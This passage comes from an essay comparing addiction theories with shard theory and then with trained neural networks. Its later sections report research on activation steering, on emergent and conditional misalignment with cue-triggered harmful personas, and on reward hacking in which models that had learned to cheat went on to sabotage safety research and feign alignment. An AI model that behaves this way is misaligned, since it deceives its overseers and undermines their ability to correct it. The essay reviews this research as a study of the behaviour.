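The rats had nonetheless learned something. The laser came on only when a rat was already close to the rod, so it couldn't by itself have drawn a rat over a barrier unless its effects outlasted the light. On the day without the laser, all of Warlow and colleagues' rats approached and touched the rod at least once before losing interest. The rest of the attraction depended on the state of the brain. In the later experiment, touches fell to about a fifth of their earlier level or less without the laser, and recovered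 the next day when it was on again.

### When a drug's pull outgrows its pleasure

Robinson and Berridge's 1993 incentive-sensitization theory of addiction depends on this separation. Because sensitization can last for years, drug cues should still trigger "wanting" long after people have stopped taking the drug and recovered from withdrawal.

The theory is meant to explain only the most compulsive cases. Robinson and Berridge cite a figure of 25 to 40 per cent for addiction among people who try heroin. Genes, sex, earlier stress and other factors affect how easily someone becomes sensitized. The pattern of use also matters. Rats that take cocaine in binges separated by pauses become more sensitized than rats with continuous access for many hours a day.

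A sensitized system overreacts to particular things, such as drug cues or vivid thoughts of taking the drug, but isn't constantly overactive. The reaction is stronger in places where the person has used the drug before. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke, who typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until they are about to land.

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction requires only that 'wanting' grow out of proportion to 'liking', so 'liking' need not fall. Critics have sometimes objected that many people with addictions enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for this objection, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed 'liking' going down. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

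People in laboratory studies have also pursued a drug without any pleasure they could report. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users similarly worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo.

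Robinson and Berridge regard this as 'wanting' without awareness. It is good evidence that pursuit can occur without conscious pleasure, but it fits shard theory just as well. If even a tiny dose of cocaine produces a reinforcement signal, it could strengthen the tendency to press that button without giving the person any idea of what the press was worth.

Parkinson's patients provide a better way to separate the theories. Up to 45 per cent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. The urges don't seem to come with greater pleasure, and patients often find them disturbing. The urges typically decline when the dose is lowered. If patients gambled more only because the drug had strengthened what they learned from each win, we would expect the urge to outlast the treatment until enough losses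 had weakened it.

### Stronger without another reward

Sensitization can increase a cue's pull without any new learning about the reward, as the recordings from the ventral pallidum suggested. Craving after people give up a drug raises a similar problem for an account based only on reinforcement, because it is often stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days. Suppose that, in the small policy from the juice example, past drug use has left a weight of 1, so that a drug cue leads to drug seeking with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.73. During a month without the drug, there is no reward to increase the weight. If the person meets the cue and gets no drug, the weight should, if anything, fall.

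A gain like Zhang and colleagues' κ can rise during that month. If it goes from 1 to 2, the probability becomes sigmoid(2), or 0.88, while the weight stays at 1. Robinson and Berridge think that tolerance and withdrawal hide the sensitization at first, and that it emerges as they fade. In that case, the gain was already high and something else was holding the behaviour back. A defender of shard theory could likewise say that the shard was always that strong but received different signals from the body during withdrawal. So the timing alone doesn't refute shard theory, but it does mean that we can't tell how strong a craving is today by counting past rewards.

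Researchers disagree even about whether addicted people have overreactive dopamine systems. Some think addiction involves too little dopamine, partly because brain scans of addicted people often show fewer D2 dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may itself reduce the receptors, that some studies don't find the reduction, and that even people with fewer receptors may react strongly to drug cues.

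Some researchers also dispute whether the theory applies to opioids, arguing that people can become addicted to them without the dopamine systems on which it depends. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

### Taking a drug to feel better

The psychologist Lee Hogarth thinks most addiction can be explained without a special 'wanting' process. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) argues that people take drugs because they expect them to be worth taking and know how to get them. Some people value drugs unusually highly to begin with. When they are also anxious, depressed, in pain or in withdrawal, they expect even more from the drug, and this temporarily outweighs their wish to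 stay off it.

Hogarth's evidence comes largely from choices. People who are more dependent on a drug will pay more for it and choose it more often over another reward. Their choices also depend on how much they value the drug at the time. In one kind of experiment, people learn to earn tobacco or food, then either smoke until they have had enough or read a health warning. They immediately choose tobacco less, even though the test gives them no rewards to learn from. Putting smokers in a bad mood can make them choose tobacco more.

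*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* reviews studies of this kind. Four of them tested whether more dependent people were slower to respond to a fall in the drug's value, and none found that they were. This is a problem for the theory that addiction is a habit, meaning a fixed response to a stimulus regardless of the drug's current value. But Robinson and Berridge reject that theory too. They point out that people with addictions often have to find new ways of getting money and new places to buy drugs, which they couldn't do by following a fixed routine.

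These experiments are less helpful for choosing between Hogarth's account and that of Robinson and Berridge, because satiety may reduce both 'wanting' and considered wanting, and stress may increase both. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* adds that goal-directed and habitual decisions rely on overlapping brain areas, so an experiment that sorts every choice into one or the other may be too crude.

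The two sides disagree more clearly about cues. Hogarth says that people's reactions to drug cues aren't reliably related to how dependent they are. This counts against sensitized reactions to cues as the main cause of addiction, because the most dependent people should then react most strongly. Robinson and Berridge cite other findings, including one that heroin users whose attention was drawn more strongly to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months.

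They also argue that a laboratory is a poor place to look for craving, since people don't expect to get drugs there. Some brain scans support this. Cocaine users had sensitized dopamine responses when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. The explanation is reasonable, though researchers could also use it to excuse almost any study that found no effect. It would be more convincing if they regularly tested the same people in both settings.

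Distress can't be the whole explanation either. One study followed cocaine users through 28 days without the drug and found no lasting mood disturbance, yet people often relapse long after withdrawal is over. Hogarth's account covers depression and anxiety as well as withdrawal, so it can explain many of these relapses, but it probably can't explain why the people who insisted that the button was worthless still pressed it for cocaine. Hogarth also accepts that several mechanisms may operate together and may differ between people. His account seems to explain much ordinary drug use better, while sensitization seems to better explain cases in which someone pursues a drug without expecting it to help.

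### The donut shard

'Wanting' can diverge from considered wanting as well as from pleasure. Usually 'wanting' and considered wanting agree, and 'wanting' adds urgency to something the person has good reason to choose. In one study that Berridge describes, thirsty people saw pictures of happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it, but their reported mood didn't change. Angry faces had the opposite effect. In both cases, what the thirsty people knew about the drink hadn't changed. Neither kind of face made a difference to people who weren't thirsty.

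In shard theory, an urge need not come from a shard, because past reinforcement builds shards and an urge can arise without it. The rats' attraction to the rod, or at least the part that disappeared with the laser, may be an urge without a shard. So may a Parkinson's patient's sudden interest in gambling.

A person can also have a donut shard without wishing to keep it. Their other shards, perhaps for health or for looking good, may favour plans that would weaken it, such as no longer buying donuts or taking a different route to work.

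Considered wanting, unlike 'wanting', depends on what one thinks the donut is worth. Wishing to be rid of the donut shard is slightly different, because it concerns what sort of person one would like to be. Someone may sensibly decide that today's donut is worth eating and still wish they were less drawn to donuts. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* makes a similar point about sensitization, in which people automatically give drug cues a high value whether or not they consciously endorse that value.

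Under both theories, we can't measure pleasure by how hard someone pursues a thing, but the reasons differ. Berridge argues that largely separate brain systems produce 'wanting' and 'liking', so a drug or an injury can change one without changing the other. In shard theory, past rewards form a donut shard, which need not contain any estimate of how pleasant donuts are.

If donuts stop giving pleasure, a donut shard should therefore fade after enough disappointing ones, like the cake shard of the person whose sense of taste had changed. A sensitized 'want' could last through many disappointments, as long as cues still set off the dopamine response. Addictive drugs complicate the comparison because they may produce a reinforcement signal without pleasure, in which case a drug shard could also keep growing.

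Robinson and Berridge think the compulsion in addiction "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it," unlike Aristotle's example of compulsion, in which a strong wind carries someone off. An addicted person can often resist, but has to do so again and again. If someone has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others, the chance of resisting 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the chance of resisting 50 in a row is about 8 per cent. A relapse therefore doesn't prove that the person never wanted to quit.

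### Explicit goals and top-down control

The cognitive science graduate who checked shard theory against psychology thought it neglected how people consciously resist their urges. Someone may reach for juice, remember being on a diet, and take water instead. Then they may remember hearing that diets are bad for mental health and change their mind again. The graduate argued that this conscious, top-down control connects experiences that separate shards would keep apart. Many of our long-term plans also come from what other people have told us or what we have seen them do, and not from rewards of our own.

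The commentator with a background in computational neuroscience added that people choose their explicit goals through a separate process. On this view, shards' predictions also can't stay private, because complex predictions have to pass through consciousness, where the rest of the mind has access to them.

The obvious reply is that some shards can plan, as in Pope and Turner's example of the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. Planning also explains many effects of being told something. In the currency experiment, for example, a shard aimed at money could use the world model to take the news into account.

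Cues that have predicted reward can capture people's attention against their will, as in the experiment with the coloured circles. This also weakens the graduate's doubt that the reward system could control what we are conscious of. If it couldn't, that would be a problem for a juice shard that brings memories of juice to mind. Attending to something on a screen isn't the same as remembering juice, but the experiment suggests that past rewards affect what people think about.

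New goals are harder to explain. Suppose someone reads an article about farming and gives up meat that evening, though nobody has ever rewarded them for refusing it. A shard theorist can say that older shards, for kindness or for keeping one's word, supported the decision. This may well be right, but one could find a suitable older shard for almost any decision. Unless we can say beforehand which shards a person has and how strong they are, attributing the decision to planning-capable shards mostly gives top-down control a new name.

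Treating cravings and plans as the same kind of thing also creates a problem. Suppose the sight of a donut adds 1 to the score a person's policy gives to eating it, and a plan to stay on a diet subtracts 1.5. The person eats the donut with probability sigmoid(−0.5), or 0.38. Now suppose stress or a drug triples the strength of the person's shards.

| State | Donut's pull | Diet plan | Probability of eating |
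|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | −1.5 | 0.38 |
| Gain of 3 on the donut's pull | 3 | −1.5 | 0.82 |
| Gain of 3 on every shard | 3 | −4.5 | 0.18 |

If the gain applied to every shard, a stressed dieter would become better at refusing donuts. Stressed dieters usually give in, so the gain has to increase the donut's pull more than it strengthens the plan to refuse. Robinson and Berridge have reason to expect this because, in their theory, dopamine-related systems intensify the urge and the frontal cortex does much of the restraining. Shard theory would have to explain why two shards formed by reinforcement respond so differently to the same change in the brain.

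## Comparable mechanisms in trained neural networks

In a living brain, it is hard to tell whether a drug has strengthened one learned tendency, all of them, or something else. With an artificial neural network, researchers can read any internal signal, change it, and rerun the same situation. Pope and Turner meant shard theory to apply to such networks as well as people, so networks should be a good place to look for shards and for anything that resembles 'wanting'.

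### The network that looked for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study supervised by Turner, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the network received an image of a maze and either moved one square or stayed put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. Training took 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, and the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

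Those rewards were equally consistent with going to the cheese and going to the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues found that the network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. It was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner, many steps from the point where the routes parted, or far from that point in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because a policy for getting cheese quickly should depend only on the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall seems to have attracted the network more than cheese equally many steps away but more distant on the screen. Mini and colleagues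 conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

The evidence for that is thin. Leaving straight-line distance out of the prediction lowered its accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. This distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four of 13 networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes.

Leaving out the distance between cheese and corner lowered accuracy more, to 75.9 per cent. The network therefore pursued cheese most reliably near the place where cheese had earned it rewards, as Pope and Turner would predict. But a general attraction to that part of the maze would also bring the network close to any cheese there, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of context on a cheese shard.

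About halfway through the network, its signals form 128 small maps of the maze, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the point where the routes parted. The move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

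They could also redirect the network by manually setting one of the 32,768 values at that stage, in a single channel, to a high number. This often sent the network past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, but it worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's location.

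These channels are a good example of the kind of representation a shard needs if it is to explain specific transfer, because they carry information about an outcome and the policy acts on that information. However, the cheese in this maze is both the cue and the reward, so we can't tell from the route whether the network was drawn to the reward itself or to something that predicts it. Sign-tracking raised the same question about the baby's juice pouch.

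### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken or strengthen the pursuit of cheese as a whole. They recorded the activations at that stage, *A*, with the network on its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. The difference is the cheese vector:

cheese vector = *A*(cheese) − *A*(no cheese)

Subtracting this vector during a run made the network much less likely to move towards the cheese. On the starting square, this follows from simple arithmetic:

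*A*(cheese) − [*A*(cheese) − *A*(no cheese)] = *A*(no cheese)

The rest of the network then receives the same input as it would from a maze without cheese. On other squares this wasn't guaranteed, but subtraction still usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

A rat given amphetamine still hears the tone, but the tone triggers stronger wanting. The nearest equivalent in the maze network would be to add the cheese vector, which doubles the difference that the cheese makes to the network's activations when the mouse is on the starting square. Adding it did not change how likely the network was to go for the cheese, and changing the vector's strength made little difference.

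A vector for the top right corner showed the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. If either vector controlled the strength of a tendency, as κ does in the model by Zhang and colleagues, we would expect it to work in both directions. These edits seem closer to changing what the network perceives than to changing how strongly a perceived cue attracts it.

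### Steering compared with a drug

Researchers have since done much more of this work, called activation steering, on language models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The experimenters take a model's average activations over answers that fit some persona, such as an unsafe one, and subtract its average over answers to the same prompts that don't fit. They then multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to another model's activations at every word or word fragment that model processes. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied such directions for character traits and called them persona vectors.

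Like a drug, steering acts at once, requires no new learning, and stops working when the experimenter withdraws it. Its effect also depends on the dose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that a weak dose does nothing useful, a strong one can damage the model's performance, and researchers mostly choose the strength by trial and error.

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to make the dose more predictable. It takes a trait description and a requested intensity, and the researchers calibrated it by measuring how strongly three models expressed each trait. The expressed intensity differed from the requested intensity by 4.7 to 6.2 points on average, counting only the targets the controller could reach during calibration (14 to 22 of 28, depending on the model).

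The likeness to a drug is weaker when the cue is absent. For example, the baby's policy has a weight of 0.5 for a visible pouch. We can strengthen the policy by multiplying this weight by 3, or by adding 1 to the score for reaching, as a constant steering vector might.

| | Pouch in view | No pouch |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gain of 3 on the weight | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Adding 1 to the score | 0.82 | 0.73 |

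The two treatments look identical when the pouch is in view, but only the constant addition makes the baby reach more when it is out of view. Wyvell and Berridge's rats behaved more like the baby with the gain, since amphetamine raised their pressing mainly while the light was on.

In a real network, however, later layers can make the same added vector matter more in some contexts than in others. Researchers can also vary the vector's strength deliberately. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that computing a separate strength for each activation elicited the intended traits better than a constant strength did in every language model tested. A strength that depends on what the model is processing is closer to a gain on a cue. But a fair comparison with amphetamine would require measuring the steered tendency both with and without a cue for it.

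The gain also comes from a different source. When the rats became short of salt, their own bodies changed how strongly the salt lever attracted them. A steered model has no comparable internal shortage. The experimenter picks the direction and either sets the strength or installs a rule that sets it. Steering experiments therefore show that a learned tendency can change strength while the weights stay fixed, but not that the network has its own mechanism for changing it.

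### Teaching a habit without spreading it

Studies that change a language model's training provide more useful evidence about which contexts activate a tendency. Researchers fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further, usually on examples of the answers it should give. They then vary the prompt and see how the model answers.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and capital letters. The model then answered unrelated requests in Spanish and capitals too. In another version, they began every training example with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they left out this instruction in the test, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They call this inoculation because asking for a trait during training reduces it later.

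Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish answers unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A small policy shows how this could work. Let *b* be the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish, let *q* be 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the weight of the instruction:

*p* = sigmoid(*b* + *w*·*q*)

Suppose *b* starts at −3 and *w* at 6. The model answers in Spanish with probability 0.05 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Training on a Spanish answer adds α(1 − *p*) to *b*, and the same amount to *w* if the instruction is present. With α at 1, one example without the instruction raises *b* by 0.95, and the probability of Spanish without the instruction rises from 0.05 to 0.11. One example with the instruction raises *b* and *w* by only 0.05 each. The probability of Spanish then stays at about 0.05 without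 the instruction and rises from 0.95 to 0.96 with it.

This resembles the blocking effect that Steinberg and colleagues studied in rats, because something else already predicts the outcome, so the learner has little error to correct.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested an implication of this idea: prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should protect better against learning it. They fine-tuned models on data that taught four kinds of unwanted behaviour. One was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answer to a test instead of solving the problem.

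In four of five cases, prompts that elicited more of the behaviour inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited any reward hacking from the untrained model, yet several still worked. One of the best contained an example of a hacked solution. So either surprise isn't the whole explanation, or the amount of hacking before training is a poor measure of surprise.

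### Misbehaviour behind a cue

After inoculation, the instruction affects the small policy as strongly as before, and something similar happens in real models. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful or deceptive answers on other topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested whether common remedies remove this effect or only confine it to certain contexts.

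In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code, the rate was 25 per cent. With only a fifth of the mixture insecure, that rate was already 22.3 per cent, and on some questions it fell as the share of insecure code rose.

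These results fit the part of shard theory that concerns context. A cue from training activated a broad tendency, rather than one memorized response, and the tendency barely appeared elsewhere. The results fit less well with the idea that a shard's strength simply depends on how often training has reinforced it. The researchers trained these models on example answers, without any reward, so the tendencies don't meet Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. Fish didn't predict anything good for the model, so we also have no reason to call the effect "wanting".

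The cues can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that would normally lead it to take on Hitler's persona when a question had a particular format. Adding an inoculation prompt during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying usually prevented this when the prompt was later removed. When the prompt was restored, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation.

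An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases, which shouldn't happen if the policy relied on the instruction's meaning. Shared words may be enough to trigger the persona, at least in some models. However, the results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer accidental triggers.

### Rewards for cheating

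A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to shard theory because it used reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share their developers' aims.

Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Later safety training on conversations removed it in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model had to carry out tasks.

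Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment on a smaller scale with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time. They had also become more misaligned in other situations, such as a test that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable also cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

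This finding is some of the best support for shard theory from language models. Both groups earned rewards for the same kind of cheating, so they should have similar cached values for it. Only the instruction present when the reward came differed, so we would expect different results if reward strengthens whatever computations are active at the time. The finding needs more replication, though, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

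Jose and Stastny then tried to teach a model the same message before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this training, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

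Other documents, which linked reward hacking with particular, previously unrelated ethical views, did steer later training in the intended direction. Jose and Stastny suggest that the training could add a new association but not overwrite an old one. This creates a practical problem for shard theory, because if the effect of a reward depends on which computations are active, we can't identify them just by asking the model what it thinks of the behaviour.

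### Differences between brains and networks

Most networks have no bodily needs. A language model doesn't run short of anything during a conversation, and the maze network had no hunger that cheese could satisfy. But designers can add needs, and *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) does this by giving a network a list of current needs as a separate input, which changes how much each reward counts. Like the algorithms that keep a separate value for each type of reward, such a network can change its behaviour as soon as its needs change. However, it learned what the needs mean during training, whereas the salt-deprived rats responded usefully to a need they had apparently never experienced before.

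Networks also don't usually have a separate Pavlovian system that can influence actions. Those that predict reward usually do so only to improve training, and adding the prediction to every action's score wouldn't change what the network does. If pressing a lever has a score of 1 and waiting has a score of 0, a standard choice rule gives pressing a probability of 0.73. If a promising cue adds 2 to both scores, the probability is still 0.73, because the rule depends only on the difference between them. To change the probability, the cue has to favour some actions over others or multiply the scores.

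Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built a system that does both. Four simulated agents searched a grid for a hidden transmitter. Besides ordinary learned values for their actions, they had a Pavlovian module that favoured moves through doors and windows, where reception tends to improve, and discouraged moves into areas without GPS. They also had a motivational signal that rose as the battery ran down and time passed:

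*M* = 0.4 · (1 − battery) + 0.4 · time

Battery and time both run from 0 to 1. The signal reduces the reward that the agents learn from, which can affect behaviour only later. It also immediately makes their choices less random, in effect by multiplying every action's score by 1 + *M*. A nearly flat battery therefore strengthens all of an agent's preferences, whereas in Berridge's theory hunger strengthens the pull of food cues in particular.

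This system comes close to cue-triggered motivation, but Shan and colleagues didn't run a transfer experiment. They assumed the agents already knew what the cues predicted, and gave them 8 points for entering a doorway. Those points also trained the ordinary action values, so an agent could learn to go through doorways simply because it earned points for doing so. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise recommends building Pavlovian learning into artificial agents, which leaves open whether training alone would produce it.

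A third difference affects what counts as evidence. Rats keep learning during a test, so it was impressive that their behaviour changed before they could have learned anything. A language model's weights are usually fixed during use, so any change in its behaviour during a conversation has to come from its inputs and activations. Change without relearning is therefore unremarkable. To resemble the salt experiment, the change would have to be useful and come from an internal need whose effect training had never shaped.

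Prompts can also set goals directly. If a user tells a language model that one kind of token has become worthless, it may stop collecting that kind because it follows instructions. People also responded to news of a currency's collapse, but a model's training text contains many descriptions of hunger, craving and addiction, and probably of transfer experiments, so the model could produce the expected behaviour by imitation. A network that has never been trained on text would allow a cleaner test.

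### A proposal for a transfer test

In a proposed experiment, researchers would train a small network from scratch in a simulated room containing red, green and blue tokens, each worth the same reward. The network would also receive readings from three gauges, one for each colour, which would stay at "normal" throughout training.

Some training runs would have two levers and no sounds, with one lever producing red tokens and the other green. Other runs would have no levers but three sounds, each followed by a token of a different colour whatever the network did. Mixing the two kinds of run would keep later training from erasing what the network had learned earlier.

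The network would also have to learn to predict its next input. Otherwise, it might not learn what the sounds mean, because a reward that arrives regardless of the network's actions gives an expected policy-gradient update of zero. Pope and Turner also assume that the brain learns by prediction, so the requirement doesn't favour Berridge's theory.

In the test, the network could press either lever and would hear each sound in turn, but would receive no tokens. The researchers would freeze the weights, which has no equivalent in experiments on rats, and measure how often the network pressed each lever with and without each sound. They would then repeat the test with the red gauge set to "low" for the first time. Control networks would get the sounds and tokens at unrelated times, and the pairing of sounds with colours would vary between networks.

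| | Shard tied to the sights and sounds present at reward | Shard with a representation of each token | Incentive salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound for red tokens | No change | More presses on the red lever | More presses on the red lever |
| Sound for blue tokens, which no lever produces | No change | No change | Possibly more presses on both levers |
| Red gauge low, no sound | No consistent change | No consistent change | Little change |
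| Red gauge low, sound for red tokens | No consistent change | No consistent addition to the sound's effect | The sound's effect grows at once |

The last column describes a network with a mechanism like κ. Berridge's theory gives no reason to expect training to create one, because the mechanism appears to depend on inborn circuits in animals. The researchers should therefore train two more groups of networks. In one, the red gauge would vary during training, and red tokens would be worth more when it was low. In the other, the gauge would stay at "normal" during training, but a fixed connection would amplify the network's prediction of a red token whenever the gauge was low.

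According to shard theory, the network with the varying gauge should respond to a low reading, because it has learned from rewards it received when the gauge was low. According to Berridge's theory, the network with the fixed connection should respond the first time the gauge drops, and mainly while the sound for red tokens is on. If it doesn't, amplifying a prediction isn't enough to produce 'wanting', and something else must connect the prediction to action.

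The most surprising result would be for an ordinary network, with no fixed connection and no experience of a low gauge, to press the red lever more when the gauge dropped and the red sound came on. If many such networks, started from different random weights, did this, then training alone could produce the kind of revaluation seen in the salt experiment, and that experiment would be much weaker evidence against shard theory.
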